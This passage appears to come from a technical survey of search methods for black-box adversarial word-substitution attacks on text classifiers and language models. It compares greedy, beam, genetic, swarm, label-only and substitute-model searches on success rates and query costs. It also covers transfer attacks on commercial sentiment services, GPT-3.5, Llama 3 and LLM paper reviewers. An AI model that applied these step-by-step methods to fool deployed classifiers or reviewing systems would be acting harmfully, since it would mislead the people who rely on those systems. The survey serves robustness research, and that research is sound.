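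With a submodular function, local search is therefore guaranteed to reach at least half of the best score. The guarantee weakens quickly when the function is not submodular. For a 20-word text with ten substitutes per word, $\xi$ is 588 if the search result and the best text each change three words and have no substitutions in common. If two changes can gain 0.001 more together than separately, the formula subtracts 0.588 from the best score before halving it. Even if the best score were 1, the guaranteed score would be only 0.21. In the example with A, B and C, two changes gain 0.42 more together than separately, which would make the guarantee useless.

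Liu and colleagues also compared the guarantee with the true optimum for one SST-2 sentence, a 27-word review that begins "Well written, nicely acted and beautifully shot and scored". They computed BERT's score for every permitted variant to find the best text and the submodularity index. The guaranteed score was very close to 0.5, and local search came near the true optimum. They conclude that local search will almost surely find an adversarial example for this sentence.

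The highest guarantee this formula can give is 0.5, because $f(C)$ is at most 1 and $\lambda$ is never positive. A two-label model errs only when the score is above 0.5, so the formula can never guarantee an error. A value so close to the maximum also means that the sentence had a best score near 1 and was almost submodular, which may not be typical.

Liu and colleagues' experiment used only one sentence, so it provides very little evidence of how often local search comes near the optimum. They had to test every variant of the sentence, so the experiment could not cover long reviews with $10^{31}$ variants. Calculating the guarantee also required the scores of all the variants, so an attacker could not use it to decide in advance whether a search was worth running.

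Success rates on many texts are more informative, because an attack can succeed without reaching the highest score. In six tests by Liu and colleagues, each on more than 1,000 texts, plain greedy search succeeded only 0.1 to 3 percentage points less often than local search. It came this close even though almost none of the texts they sampled met the condition for the classical guarantees.

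## Greedy search compared with other search methods

Greedy search keeps one text at a time and never undoes a change. Beam search, genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimization keep several texts at once, while local search keeps one text but can undo or swap its changes. These four methods can find adversarial examples that greedy search misses, though usually with more queries.

### How the alternatives work

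Beam search tries every permitted single change, as full greedy search does, but after each round it keeps the best $b$ texts instead of only the best one. In the A, B, C example, a beam of width two keeps C and A after the first round, then adds B to A and finds the adversarial example. The same beam would also have found "a terrific and stirring little film", because it would have kept "terrific" alongside "grand". A beam can still miss a pair of changes if enough other changes look better at first. Beam search also needs more queries. For three changes to a 20-word text with ten substitutes per word, a beam of width eight needs up to 3,160 queries, compared with 570 for full greedy search.

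A genetic algorithm combines texts from a population. Yoo and colleagues tested a version with a population of 60 texts and at most 20 rounds. In each round, the algorithm picks pairs of texts, favouring those with high scores, and builds a new text from each pair by taking some words from each text. It then replaces a random word in the new text with the best permitted substitute. If one text in a pair contains change A and the other contains change B, the new text may contain both. This depends on chance, so two runs on the same original text can end differently.

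Particle swarm optimization also keeps a population, and Yoo and colleagues again used 60 texts and at most 20 rounds. Each text takes on a randomly selected permitted change and copies words from its own best version so far and from the best text that any member of the swarm has found. The search scores every permitted change to every text before it selects one for each text, so a single round can use as many queries as 60 rounds of full greedy search.

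At each step, the local search of Liu and colleagues compares every way to add a change, remove one or exchange one for another, and makes the move with the highest score. In the A, B, C example, it first reaches C and A, as greedy search does, and then exchanges C for B. The algorithm as printed allows this because it permits exchanges between different words. In their worked example, however, an exchange only gives an already changed word a different substitute, turning "I like this movie" into "I favor this movie". A search limited to such exchanges would stop at C and A.

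*Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) measures this kind of failure in another field. It studies systems that write a program from sample inputs and outputs, and attackers who corrupt those samples. On tasks where the attack needed two corruptions, exact search and a beam search of width 32 found the attacks, but greedy search didn't because the first corruption looked harmless on its own.

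### A benchmark with fixed search spaces

Yoo and colleagues compared search methods by running each one on the same texts with the same substitutes and constraints. They attacked BERT classifiers trained on Yelp reviews, film reviews and SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. They also attacked LSTMs trained on the two review datasets. Each attack used 500 or 1,000 texts and had no query limit.

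Every comparison covers three search spaces. The first takes substitutes from the same embedding space as TextFooler but requires a similarity of at least 0.9 between words instead of about 0.7. The second uses WordNet, a database of synonyms, and the third uses HowNet, which describes words by basic units of meaning. All three require a substitute to have the same part of speech as the word it replaces, and the whole text to stay highly similar to the original.

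The table shows the results for BERT on Yelp. The last two columns are for the embedding space.

| Search method | Success, embeddings | Success, WordNet | Success, HowNet | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random word order | 29.9% | 53.9% | 72.3% | 61 | 8.18% |
| Greedy, ranking by deletion | 33.7% | 54.3% | 91.9% | 189 | 6.85% |
| Full greedy | 39.5% | 63.2% | 93.2% | 810 | 3.41% |
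| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 62.1% | 89.3% | 5,098 | 5.06% |
| Beam of width eight | 42.7% | 67.3% | 95.6% | 5,546 | 3.20% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 74.9% | 96.6% | 20,279 | 6.61% |

In the embedding space, full greedy search had a success rate 5.8 percentage points higher than ranking by deletion and used about four times as many queries. Beam search raised the success rate by another 3.2 points, and swarm search by a further 4.5. Based on query averages that cover only successful attacks, each additional adversarial example took about 4,400 queries when moving from ranking to full greedy search, 64,000 from full greedy search to beam search, and 160,000 from beam search to swarm search. At \$0.0001 per query, that is \$0.44, \$6.40 and \$16. Including failed attacks would raise all three figures.

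The additional queries also affected the quality of the examples. Yoo and colleagues compared quality only on texts for which every method had found an adversarial example, so weaker methods did not gain an advantage by succeeding only on easy texts. In a 100-word review, ranking by deletion changed about seven words and beam search about three. Full greedy search achieved nearly all of this reduction. Swarm search had the highest success rate but changed almost as many words as ranking by deletion. Its examples also read less naturally according to one automatic measure, perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text less predictable. Swarm search raised perplexity by 47%, compared with 20% for beam search.

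The gaps between methods were usually smaller than in these Yelp results. Across all 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, beam search had an average success rate 2.1 percentage points higher than full greedy search, and the swarm method's was 1.2 points higher than beam search's. The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 combinations but had a higher success rate in only one.

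Text length affects which method best balances success rate against the number of queries. On the short SNLI pairs in the embedding space, where ranking uses more queries than it saves, even beam search needed fewer queries than ranking by deletion (18 versus 22 on average) and succeeded slightly more often (20.1% versus 18.5%). Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked greedy search for anything longer than a few sentences. For the highest success rate on long texts, regardless of the number of queries, they recommend beam search or particle swarm optimization.

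### The effect of the search space

The choice of search space mattered far more than the choice of search method. For BERT on Yelp, success rates in the embedding space ranged from 29.9% to 47.2% depending on the method. With deletion ranking, switching from embeddings to HowNet raised the rate from 33.7% to 91.9%. Even greedy search in random order did better with HowNet than particle swarm search did with embeddings.

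Zhu, Zhao and Wu (2023) measured both effects in *BeamAttack*, using attacks against BERT on short film reviews. Their search works through the words in order of importance but keeps several texts at each step. Widening the beam from one to ten raised the success rate from 89.0% to 92.6% and the average number of queries from 101 to 516. Keeping a beam of one and taking substitutes from BERT instead of an embedding space raised success to 93.6% with no additional queries. Using both sources raised it to 95.3% with 140 queries. But substitutes from BERT fit the sentence without necessarily meaning the same as the original words, so a higher success rate may include more invalid examples.

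### Replacing the search in existing attacks

Liu and colleagues took five published attacks and replaced the search method with local search, keeping the same substitutes and constraints. They made 26 comparisons across different models and datasets, covering sentiment, news topics, sentence pairs, question answering and translation. They used texts of 10 to 100 words and counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 25% of the words.

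Local search had the higher success rate in 25 of the 26 comparisons. The exception was BERT on IMDB, where particle swarm optimization succeeded on 94.8% of the reviews and local search on 94.2%. The table gives four of the other comparisons, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Attacked model and texts | Original search | Success with original search | Success with local search |
|---|---|---|---|
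| BERT, film reviews | Greedy, ranking by deletion (TextFooler) | 78.6% (128) | 92.9% (614) |
| Character-level CNN, news articles | Greedy, PWWS ranking | 74.3% (75) | 82.6% (165) |
| LSTM, IMDB | Genetic algorithm | 94.6% (2,257) | 99.3% (665) |
| BERT, SST-2 film reviews | Particle swarm | 89.4% (1,642) | 89.6% (344) |

Local search was clearly more query-efficient than the two population methods, matching or beating their success rates in most cases, often with a small fraction of the queries. Its advantage over the swarm in success rate alone is less certain. For BERT on SST-2, the main results give local search 89.6%, but an appendix gives 88.9% for what appears to be the same test. With the lower figure, the swarm would win a second comparison.

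Local search found many more adversarial examples than ranked greedy search, but used nearly five times as many queries on the film reviews. Undoing changes probably explains little of the improvement, because full greedy search, which can't undo changes either, did almost as well as local search in separate tests in the same study. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on film reviews with HowNet substitutes, ranking by deletion succeeded 53.6% of the time, full greedy search 78.6% and beam search 81.2%. In both studies, most of the improvement over ranking came from comparing changes to all the words at every step.

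Some of the gap may instead come from how the tests were run. The 25% limit in Liu and colleagues' experiments allows only two changes in a ten-word sentence, which leaves ranked search little room for its unnecessary changes. In Yoo and colleagues' pseudocode, ranked search ends as soon as it reaches a word with no permitted substitute. If their software did the same, it would have stopped on some texts before trying every word.

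A weak version of greedy search can also make a competing method look better. In *Adversarial Attack on Sentiment Classification*, Tsai, Yang and Chen (2019) attacked a convolutional network with full access to its gradients. Their "global search" used the gradients to choose which words to change and succeeded on 72% of IMDB reviews, compared with 65% for greedy search. But their greedy search replaced words in reading order, so it could use up its permitted changes before reaching the important words. When they lowered the limit from 20% of the words to 10%, greedy search's success rate fell to 18%.

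### When a simple method is enough

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) question whether such benchmarks can measure search at all. They attacked the same kind of BERT classifiers, for film reviews and sentence pairs, using substitutes from the embedding space. Their simplest methods go through the words in random order and try only one substitute for each, either a random one, the closest in meaning or the farthest, and keep it if it raises the score. Another version, continued sampling, goes through the text repeatedly and may change the same word more than once.

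The table gives the results for film reviews. The "strict" columns show searches that use the constraints from Yoo and colleagues' embedding space, and the "none" columns show searches with no constraints on meaning or grammar.

| Search method | Success, strict | Queries, strict | Success, none | Queries, none | Words changed, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random substitute per word | 11.5% | 5 | 68.3% | 12 | 50.6% |
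| One farthest substitute per word | 12.3% | 5 | 78.3% | 11 | 27.1% |
| Continued random sampling | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
| Greedy, ranking by deletion | 17.0% | 30 | 99.8% | 148 | 16.4% |
| Full greedy | 20.6% | 35 | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Beam of width eight | 21.8% | 175 | 100% | 2,504 | 8.9% |
| Particle swarm | 22.0% | 2,456 | 100% | 4,010 | 10.5% |

Under strict constraints, continued random sampling matched ranking by deletion while using half as many queries, although it had the advantage of being able to change a word again. Trying one substitute per word found more than half as many adversarial examples as the best search. Berger and colleagues attribute this to how few choices the constraints leave. When a word has only one permitted substitute, a random choice is also the best one. At a similarity of 0.9, the average word in the embedding space has only 0.72 neighbours,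 and words with any neighbours have 2.63 on average.

Judging by these numbers, exhaustive search would often have been practical. About 27% of the words in the embedding space have a neighbour. A 20-word review with five such words would have roughly $3.63^5 \approx 630$ variants, so trying them all would take about a quarter of the queries the swarm used. This estimate is rough because the words in reviews may have more neighbours than the average word in the embedding space.

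Without constraints, nearly every search succeeded on nearly every text, so success rates again didn't show which of the better methods was best. Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict for useful research on search methods. Their results support this for short texts in the strict embedding space, but not the broader claim in their subtitle that simple heuristics are enough. Trying one random substitute per word found only about half as many examples as beam search. Without constraints, continued sampling succeeded almost as often as full greedy search but changed four times as many words, which would make the altered review much harder to pass off as the original.

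The choice of search method also matters more when texts are longer or words have more substitutes. In the same strict embedding space, success on Yelp reviews ranged from 29.9% to 47.2%, because a long review offers more positions to combine. For film reviews with HowNet substitutes, it ranged from 48.8% for random order to 82.4% for the swarm. A benchmark can separate search methods only if many of its texts have adversarial examples that are hard to find. The strict embedding space has too few adversarial examples, and the unconstrained one has so many that most searches find one. Adversarial examples are also too easy to find in some of Liu and colleagues' tests. Against an LSTM on IMDB, for example, full greedy search succeeded on 99.8% of the reviews and local search on 99.9%.

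### Trying every combination at a few positions

A search can also combine greedy and exhaustive steps. It first ranks the words, chooses the $M$ most important, and keeps the $N$ substitutes for each that lower the correct label's probability most. It then tries all $N^M$ combinations. The greedy steps keep the number of combinations small, and the exhaustive step can find substitutes that work well only together.

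For the invented review, the search might choose "superb" and "moving" and keep all three substitutes for each. It would then try nine combinations, including "a terrific and stirring little film", which both greedy methods missed. Suppose a 20-word text has ten substitutes per word, and the search chooses three positions and keeps four substitutes for each. It needs 20 queries to rank the words, 30 to compare the substitutes at the chosen positions and $4^3 = 64$ to try the combinations. The total of 114 is about twice the 50 queries for ranked greedy search and a fifth of the 570 for full greedy search.

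Rafiei Asl, Rafiei and colleagues (2024), in *A Semantic, Syntactic, And Context-Aware Natural Language Adversarial Example Generator*, use this method in an attack called SSCAE. If no combination fools the model, SSCAE keeps the best one and moves on to the next group of words. On IMDB, it succeeded on about 85% of reviews when it changed one word at a time, and on 91.6% when it tried combinations of two words with four substitutes each. The researchers chose groups of three words for their main experiments and tested at most 256 combinations per group.

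The exhaustive step covers only the positions that the ranking selects. In the A, B, C example, a search that chose C's word and one other would still miss the combination of A and B. SSCAE also replaces every word in a group at once, so the combinations never include an original word. This may be why it changed 10.8% of the words in IMDB reviews, compared with 6.5% for TextFooler, although it changed fewer on Yelp.

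The comparison between group sizes is better evidence for the method than SSCAE's advantage over other attacks. On Yelp, SSCAE reduced BERT's accuracy to 1.6% with an average of 112 queries, while TextFooler reduced it to 6.3% with 758. But SSCAE also uses different substitutes and similarity thresholds, so the search method may not explain all of the difference. In addition, one of SSCAE's published examples of a successful attack changes "Great location!" to "Terrible location!", which reverses the meaning.

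### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent attacks still tend to find more adversarial examples when they search more widely, but their search spaces also differ, so it is hard to tell how much the search itself contributes. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) compares a beam search with BERT-ATTACK, a ranked greedy attack that takes its substitutes from BERT. The beam search fooled an adversarially trained RoBERTa model on 87% to 100% of texts across five misinformation tasks, compared with 32% to 79% for BERT-ATTACK. However, the beam search could also delete words, and human judges found that only 7% of a sample of its examples kept the original meaning. In one test on BERT, it also needed about twice as many queries as a genetic algorithm.

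Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, report better results for a genetic algorithm than Yoo and colleagues did. They attacked a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. In the best case, their algorithm lowered a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, an earlier attack that uses BERT to suggest words, lowered it to 27.6%. But the genetic algorithm changed nearly twice as many words as BAE and had no constraints on part of speech or similarity. In their illustration of how the algorithm stores changes, "green grapes are very tasty" becomes "green apples are highly tasty", which changes the meaning. The results therefore don't overturn the earlier finding that a genetic algorithm is usually worse than beam search in the same search space.

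The ranking of attacks can also reverse when the query budget changes. When Guo and colleagues tested attacks using film reviews and a "tiny" budget, TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word replacements, succeeded on 42% of texts and TextFooler on 26%. With a "moderate" budget, TextBugger succeeded on 78% and TextFooler on 96%.

None of these studies compares greedy, beam and swarm search on a large language model while keeping the search space fixed, so it is unclear whether the ranking that Yoo and colleagues found for BERT also applies to such models. *PivotAttack* (2026) includes a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model, but it compares searches that use only the model's predicted labels.

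In practice, the choice of search method often depends on how many queries it needs. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) attacks large language models that review scientific papers, and uses ranked greedy search for four of its five attacks. To limit queries, it changes only the 50 most important words. Two of the attacks also try at most 15 substitutes for each word, so after the ranking they need at most 750 queries per paper to test replacements. For a paper with 5,000 changeable words and 15 substitutes per word, full greedy search could need 75,000 queries to choose its first change, and beam search or swarm search would need at least as many.

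## Searching with few queries or with labels only

Ranking the words of a 5,000-word paper by deletion takes 5,000 queries before the attack changes anything. Several newer methods find important words with far fewer queries, though they still need the model's scores. Other methods need only its labels, and an attacker with suitable substitute models can do the whole search without querying the target.

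### Finding important words by halving the text

Ghosh and Rusert (2025), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, use a method modelled on binary search instead of ranking words by deletion. BinarySelect queries the model once without the first half of the text and once without the second half. It then splits the half whose removal lowered the correct label's probability more, and repeats the process until one word is left.

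The BinarySelect paper uses the example "This movie is definitely the worst I have ever seen", which a classifier rates as negative with a probability of 0.9. The probability falls to 0.7 without the first five words and to 0.4 without the last five, so the search continues in the last five. Deleting "worst I" lowers it to 0.3, while deleting "have ever seen" lowers it only to 0.6. The last two queries delete "worst" and "I" separately, giving 0.2 and 0.6. BinarySelect therefore finds "worst" in six queries, while ranking every word by deletion would take ten.

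Each split takes two queries, so finding the first word in a text of $n$ words takes about $2\log_2 n$ queries, or at most 26 for the 5,000-word paper. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, BinarySelect found its first word in 17 queries on average, compared with 231 for ranking by deletion. To find the next word, it reuses earlier replies and returns to the most promising part it has not fully explored. Finding ten words took 57 queries.

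Halving can lead the search to the wrong word. Suppose that the most important word lowers the probability by 0.20 and no other word in its half has an effect, while the other half has three words that lower it by 0.10 each. If the effects add up, deleting the second half lowers the probability by 0.30, so the search goes there first. In 583 of the 1,000 IMDB reviews, BinarySelect's first ten words did not include the word ranked highest by deletion. Ten randomly chosen words did not include it in 921 reviews.

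Ghosh and Rusert then used both methods in an attack that replaced at most 15 words with WordNet synonyms. The table shows the results for BERT.

| Texts | Queries, deletion | Queries, halving | Accuracy after attack, deletion | Accuracy after attack, halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 222 | 150 | 47.2% | 52.6% |
| IMDB | 317 | 173 | 54.4% | 70.0% |
| AG News | 125 | 127 | 62.6% | 64.4% |

On Yelp, halving used 32% fewer queries but succeeded less often, leaving the model's accuracy about five points higher. The number of queries per adversarial example therefore fell by only about 25%, from roughly 420 to 320. On IMDB, it fell by about 15%. Articles in the news dataset average only 43 words, so halving could eliminate few queries there.

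Halving also loses its advantage when the attack may change any number of words. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, it used 526 queries per IMDB review in this setting, while ranking by deletion used 407. If halving has to examine every word, it also queries all the larger parts of the text, so it needs nearly twice as many queries as the text has words.

### Combining halving with deletion

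*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* describes several ways to combine the two methods. Hybrid Select divides the text into two, three or six parts and keeps dividing the most important one. Once a part contains less than 10% of the text's words, it deletes the words in that part one at a time. A sentence-level version first finds the most important sentence, so it does not cut sentences in half. Dynamic Select uses a separate set of texts to learn how many parts work best for each text length.

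The table shows the results for DistilBERT on IMDB, with no limit on the number of changed words. The query averages cover only successful attacks.

| Method | Success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion | 99% | 425 | 7% |
| BinarySelect | 98% | 484 | 9% |
| Dynamic | 98% | 456 | 8% |
| Hybrid, three parts | 98% | 392 | 8% |
| Hybrid by sentence, three parts | 98% | 362 | 9% |
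| Dynamic and hybrid together | 99% | 395 | 8% |

The sentence-level version used 25% fewer queries than BinarySelect, but only 15% fewer than ordinary ranking. Results for larger models varied. Against GPT-2 on IMDB, the three-part hybrid reduced the average number of queries from 593 to 475 and raised the success rate from 90% to 98%. Against Llama 3, it reduced the average only from 430 to 427. On Yelp reviews with GPT-2, ordinary ranking used the fewest queries.

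A search can also save queries when it chooses substitutes. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) records how much each substitute lowered the model's score in earlier texts. When the same word comes up again, it tries only the substitutes with the best records. It used 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler on average across nine tests. Against BERT on short film reviews, the average fell from 145 queries to 86, while accuracy after the attack rose only from 9.5% to 10.5%. Like Li and Yang's reuse of earlier replies, the method doesn't help someone attacking a single text.

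### Starting from a wrong answer

All of these methods compare probabilities. With label-only access, a search usually has to make the model wrong first and improve the text afterwards. In their label-only attack of 2020, Maheshwary and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Choose 30% of the words at random. Replace them one at a time with random synonyms, querying the model after each replacement, and stop when the label flips.
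2. Put each original word back on its own and query the model again. Make a list of the words whose return leaves the answer wrong.
3. Restore the listed words one after another, starting with the one that brings the text closest in meaning to the original. Stop before a restoration that would make the answer correct again.

For a 20-word text, this takes at most 18 queries. A genetic algorithm then looks for closer synonyms and more original words to restore. The model returns no scores to guide the search, so the algorithm maximizes similarity to the original and discards any text that the model labels correctly.

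Suppose the random replacements turn the invented review "a superb and moving little film" into "a grand and affecting small picture", and the model classifies the result as negative. If the label stays negative after the search restores "little" and "film", the search ends with "a grand and affecting little film", the same adversarial example that greedy search found. But the search might have picked "splendid" and "touching" instead of "grand" and "affecting", and those words hardly affect the model's prediction. It would then have needed more changes to flip the label, or might have failed.

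The first text that the model misclassifies is therefore usually a poor one, because the search chooses words without knowing which ones matter and replaces them with random synonyms even when closer ones would have worked. In a 215-word review, the 30% limit allows 64 replacements. Undoing the unnecessary ones takes queries, so many remain when the budget is small. When Guo and colleagues ran this attack against BERT on short film reviews, 31% of the words in its finished examples were still changed after 50 queries, and 24% after 150.

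### Sampling combinations of changes

Guo and colleagues argue that most label-only attacks improve this first text greedily. These attacks choose a substitute at one position, fix it and move to the next, so each choice rules out more combinations. Guo and colleagues' method, LBA, can return to a position any number of times.

At each step, LBA picks one of the positions that the random start changed and puts in a random synonym. Before querying the model, it estimates how promising the new text is by multiplying two numbers. One measures quality, based on similarity to the original, the share of changed words, grammar and how predictable the text is to GPT-2. The other depends on how often changes at that position have appeared in texts that flipped the label:

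$$A_j = \frac{e^{f(j)}}{\sum_t e^{f(t)}}$$

Here $f(j)$ is the count for position $j$. A position with three more flips than another has about 20 times its weight, because $e^3 \approx 20$. LBA compares the new text's estimate with the current text's and decides partly at random whether to accept the new text. It queries the model only on texts it accepts. If one of them fools the model, LBA also tries to restore more of the original words.

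This avoids locking in changes, but it does not cover every combination, because LBA samples only from positions where the original and the first adversarial text differ. If the random start fooled the model without changing a particular word, LBA never tries changing that word, even if the best combination changes it.

The table shows results for BERT at the smallest budgets that Guo and colleagues tested. TextHoaxer changed the fewest words among the earlier label-only attacks. It uses labels to estimate useful directions in the embedding space.

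| Texts | Query budget | Success, all label-only attacks | Words changed, Maheshwary et al. | Words changed, TextHoaxer | Words changed, LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 90.7% | 31.0% | 21.6% | 14.0% |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 25.4% | 14.3% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 34.2% | 17.2% | 8.2% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 22.9% | 14.1% | 4.2% |

The label-only attacks all have the same success rate because they share the same random start, which determines whether the attack succeeds. The 97.1% success rate on Yelp therefore comes from random replacement. LBA's contribution is to leave fewer changed words in the final text, about 12 in an average Yelp review compared with 26 for TextHoaxer.

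Random replacement succeeded more often than TextFooler, even though TextFooler had access to scores. With 200 queries, TextFooler fooled BERT on only 32% of Yelp reviews. The reviews averaged 152 words, so ranking the words alone used most of the queries.

But many of the label-only successes were not valid. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label the examples from the smallest budgets. Its answer matched the original label for 94.7% of LBA's Yelp examples and 91.9% of its IMDB examples, but for only 66.2% of its short film reviews. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the unaltered film reviews correctly, so its errors explain only part of the shortfall. Counting only examples that kept their label would reduce LBA's success rate on film reviews from 90.7% to about 60%.

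Ten volunteers labelled examples made with slightly larger budgets, with similar results. They assigned the original label to 70.4% of LBA's film reviews and 90.6% of its IMDB reviews. For the other label-only attacks, the figures were 62.8% to 67.5% for film reviews and 64.4% to 88.6% for IMDB reviews.

Changing fewer words did not always preserve the label better. TextHoaxer changed 50% more words than LBA in the film reviews, yet GPT-4o's answers matched the original label almost as often (66.1%). The share of changed words also does not measure how strange the new words are. In one restaurant review, LBA fooled Llama 2 by changing only two words, but one change turned "top notch" into "top buttocks".

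### Finding the words that hold a label in place

*PivotAttack* describes a label-only search that starts from the original text. It looks for a small group of words that, when left unchanged, usually keep the model's label the same even if the search masks other words at random. Masking many words at once flips the label much more often than changing one word does, so each query provides more information.

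For each candidate group of words, the search estimates the share of masked texts that keep their label. It chooses which group to test next with a multi-armed bandit method, which concentrates queries on the groups whose ranking is hardest to determine. Once the search has found a group, it replaces those words with synonyms. If queries remain, it moves on to other words that did well in the tests.

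Testing words in groups can reveal combinations that affect the label. In "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", PivotAttack chose "hard" and "resist", which both sound negative alone but express praise together. Group testing can also help when either of two words is enough to keep the label at "positive", which ranking by deletion can miss. Keeping either word while masking the other leaves the label unchanged, which shows that each word matters.

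The search still builds its group greedily. It starts with no words and repeatedly adds the word that gives the best estimate, until about 85% of masked texts keep their label. The search may miss a useful pair if neither word looks useful alone. Keeping several groups at each step, as beam search does, would reduce this risk but use more queries.

With a budget of 100 queries, the estimates are also rough. The bandit method can use up to 80 of them, too few to test each word separately in a Yelp review of average length (133 words). With the published settings, its theoretical guarantee is almost meaningless, because it ensures only that, with a probability of at least 15%, the chosen group's share is within 90 percentage points of the best group's.

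Choosing the group at random instead of with the bandit method lowered the success rate against an LSTM from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on short film reviews. Most of the successes therefore did not depend on the bandit method.

The table shows success rates with 100 queries for BERT and for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model fine-tuned for each task. The comparison columns give the best result among seven other label-only attacks.

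| Texts | BERT, PivotAttack | BERT, best other | Qwen2.5, PivotAttack | Qwen2.5, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 9.7% | 9.7% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Amazon reviews | 15.5% | 16.3% | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 30.6% | 27.2% | 29.6% | 26.8% |
| Yahoo questions | 39.7% | 39.0% | 46.2% | 45.8% |
| Other short film reviews | 47.5% | 41.3% | 32.1% | 30.0% |

PivotAttack had a clear advantage on the short film reviews. Elsewhere the differences were small, and with 1,000 test texts per dataset, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is about two texts. On Yelp with BERT, another attack, HyGloadAttack, had the same success rate as PivotAttack but changed 2.1% of the words, compared with 1.0% for PivotAttack.

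The success rate was much higher for Qwen2.5-1.5B without fine-tuning, at 93.5% on Yahoo questions. But that model had sorted only 23.7% of the questions into the right topic before the attack, so this result is weak evidence of how well the attack works on models that are good at the task.

### Why success rates of 97% and 9.7% can both be correct

LBA and PivotAttack both attacked BERT on Yelp reviews using only labels, but the reported success rate was 97.1% for LBA with 200 queries and 9.7% for PivotAttack with 100. A more important difference than the number of queries is that LBA's random start could keep replacing words until the label flipped, while PivotAttack rejects texts with too many changes. Its successful examples on Yelp changed only about one word in a hundred.

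Reported success rates for LeapAttack, an earlier label-only method, vary widely with test conditions. Against BERT on Yelp, it succeeded on 97.1% of reviews in Guo and colleagues' tests with 200 queries. With the same budget of 100 queries, *SEP-Attack* reports a success rate of 31.7% and *PivotAttack* reports 6.1%. The studies may have used different BERT classifiers and different reviews, so only comparisons within one study can show which method is better.

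*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) includes these limits in its definition of success. A text counts only if the model mislabels it, the share of changed words is low enough, the meaning is similar enough to the original, and the attack stayed within its query budget.

Chen and colleagues also use the fact that different attacks succeed on different texts. They run three label-only attacks in a row, each starting from the original text with whatever queries are left. A weak attack can be a better second choice than a strong one if it succeeds on texts that the first attack misses. The order matters because an unsuccessful first attack may leave few queries for the others. Seven attacks give 210 possible sequences of three. Chen and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to choose one, testing sequences on 100 film reviews with BERT, and then applied the chosen sequence to other datasets and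 models. They report that it consistently did better than strong single attacks.

### Searching on substitute models

A search on substitute models can use their scores even if the target returns only labels. However, examples built on a single substitute often fail to transfer to the target. Lv and colleagues created adversarial Yelp reviews using a small convolutional network. The reviews lowered that network's accuracy from 94.0% to 1.2%, but lowered BERT's only from 97.0% to 91.3%.

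*SEP-Attack* describes a search that uses four substitutes at once. To attack BERT, it used two related models, ALBERT and RoBERTa, along with an LSTM and a convolutional network. The search combines their scores with several different sets of weights to produce varied candidates. It then makes small changes to each candidate and prefers candidates that still mislead the substitutes after these changes, since an example that works only with one exact wording is less likely to transfer. Finally, it sends up to ten texts to the target and succeeds if the target mislabels any of them.

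The table compares SEP-Attack with the best of six attacks that searched by querying BERT directly.

| Texts | SEP-Attack, 10 queries | Best direct search, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| AG News | 58.8% | 40.5% |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 45.9% |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 45.4% |

The gap is widest for long reviews, where 100 queries are too few even to rank all the words. SEP-Attack can query its substitutes as often as necessary, so the limit on queries to the target hardly restricts its search. It also did better than two earlier transfer attacks, which succeeded on 27.5% and 42.7% of the Yelp reviews with the same ten queries. Removing the final selection step lowered its success rate on AG News only slightly, from 58.8% to 58.4%.

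The examples also transferred to commercial services and larger models. On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack succeeded against Google Cloud's sentiment analysis 75.3% of the time and against Alibaba Cloud's 64.1% of the time. Against GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 64.4% of Yelp reviews and 32.3% of news articles. Against Llama 3 8B, the rates were 65.0% and 38.7%.

An attacker can easily find public data to train substitutes for classifiers of film reviews or news topics. If a company's private classifier uses labels that no public dataset contains, the attacker would first have to collect training examples, possibly by querying the target.

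## How constraints decide the quality of what is found

Most published success rates count every text that changes the model's answer and passes the attack's constraints. Software checks those constraints, and each check measures something simpler than whether a reader would still give the text its original label. The success rate can therefore include texts that a reader would label differently.

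### Distance between words

Attacks differ widely in how similar a replacement word's embedding must be to the original's. The version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues tested required a similarity of only 0.5, compared with 0.9 in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how well this similarity separates proper synonyms from other words. They used the words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles and a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The similarity scored 0.98 for antonyms and 0.90 for random common words, so the constraint catches most of these. It scored only 0.63 for synonyms of the word in a different sense, and 0.43 for other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". These forms tend to be closer to the original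 word than real synonyms are, so raising the minimum similarity removes synonyms first.

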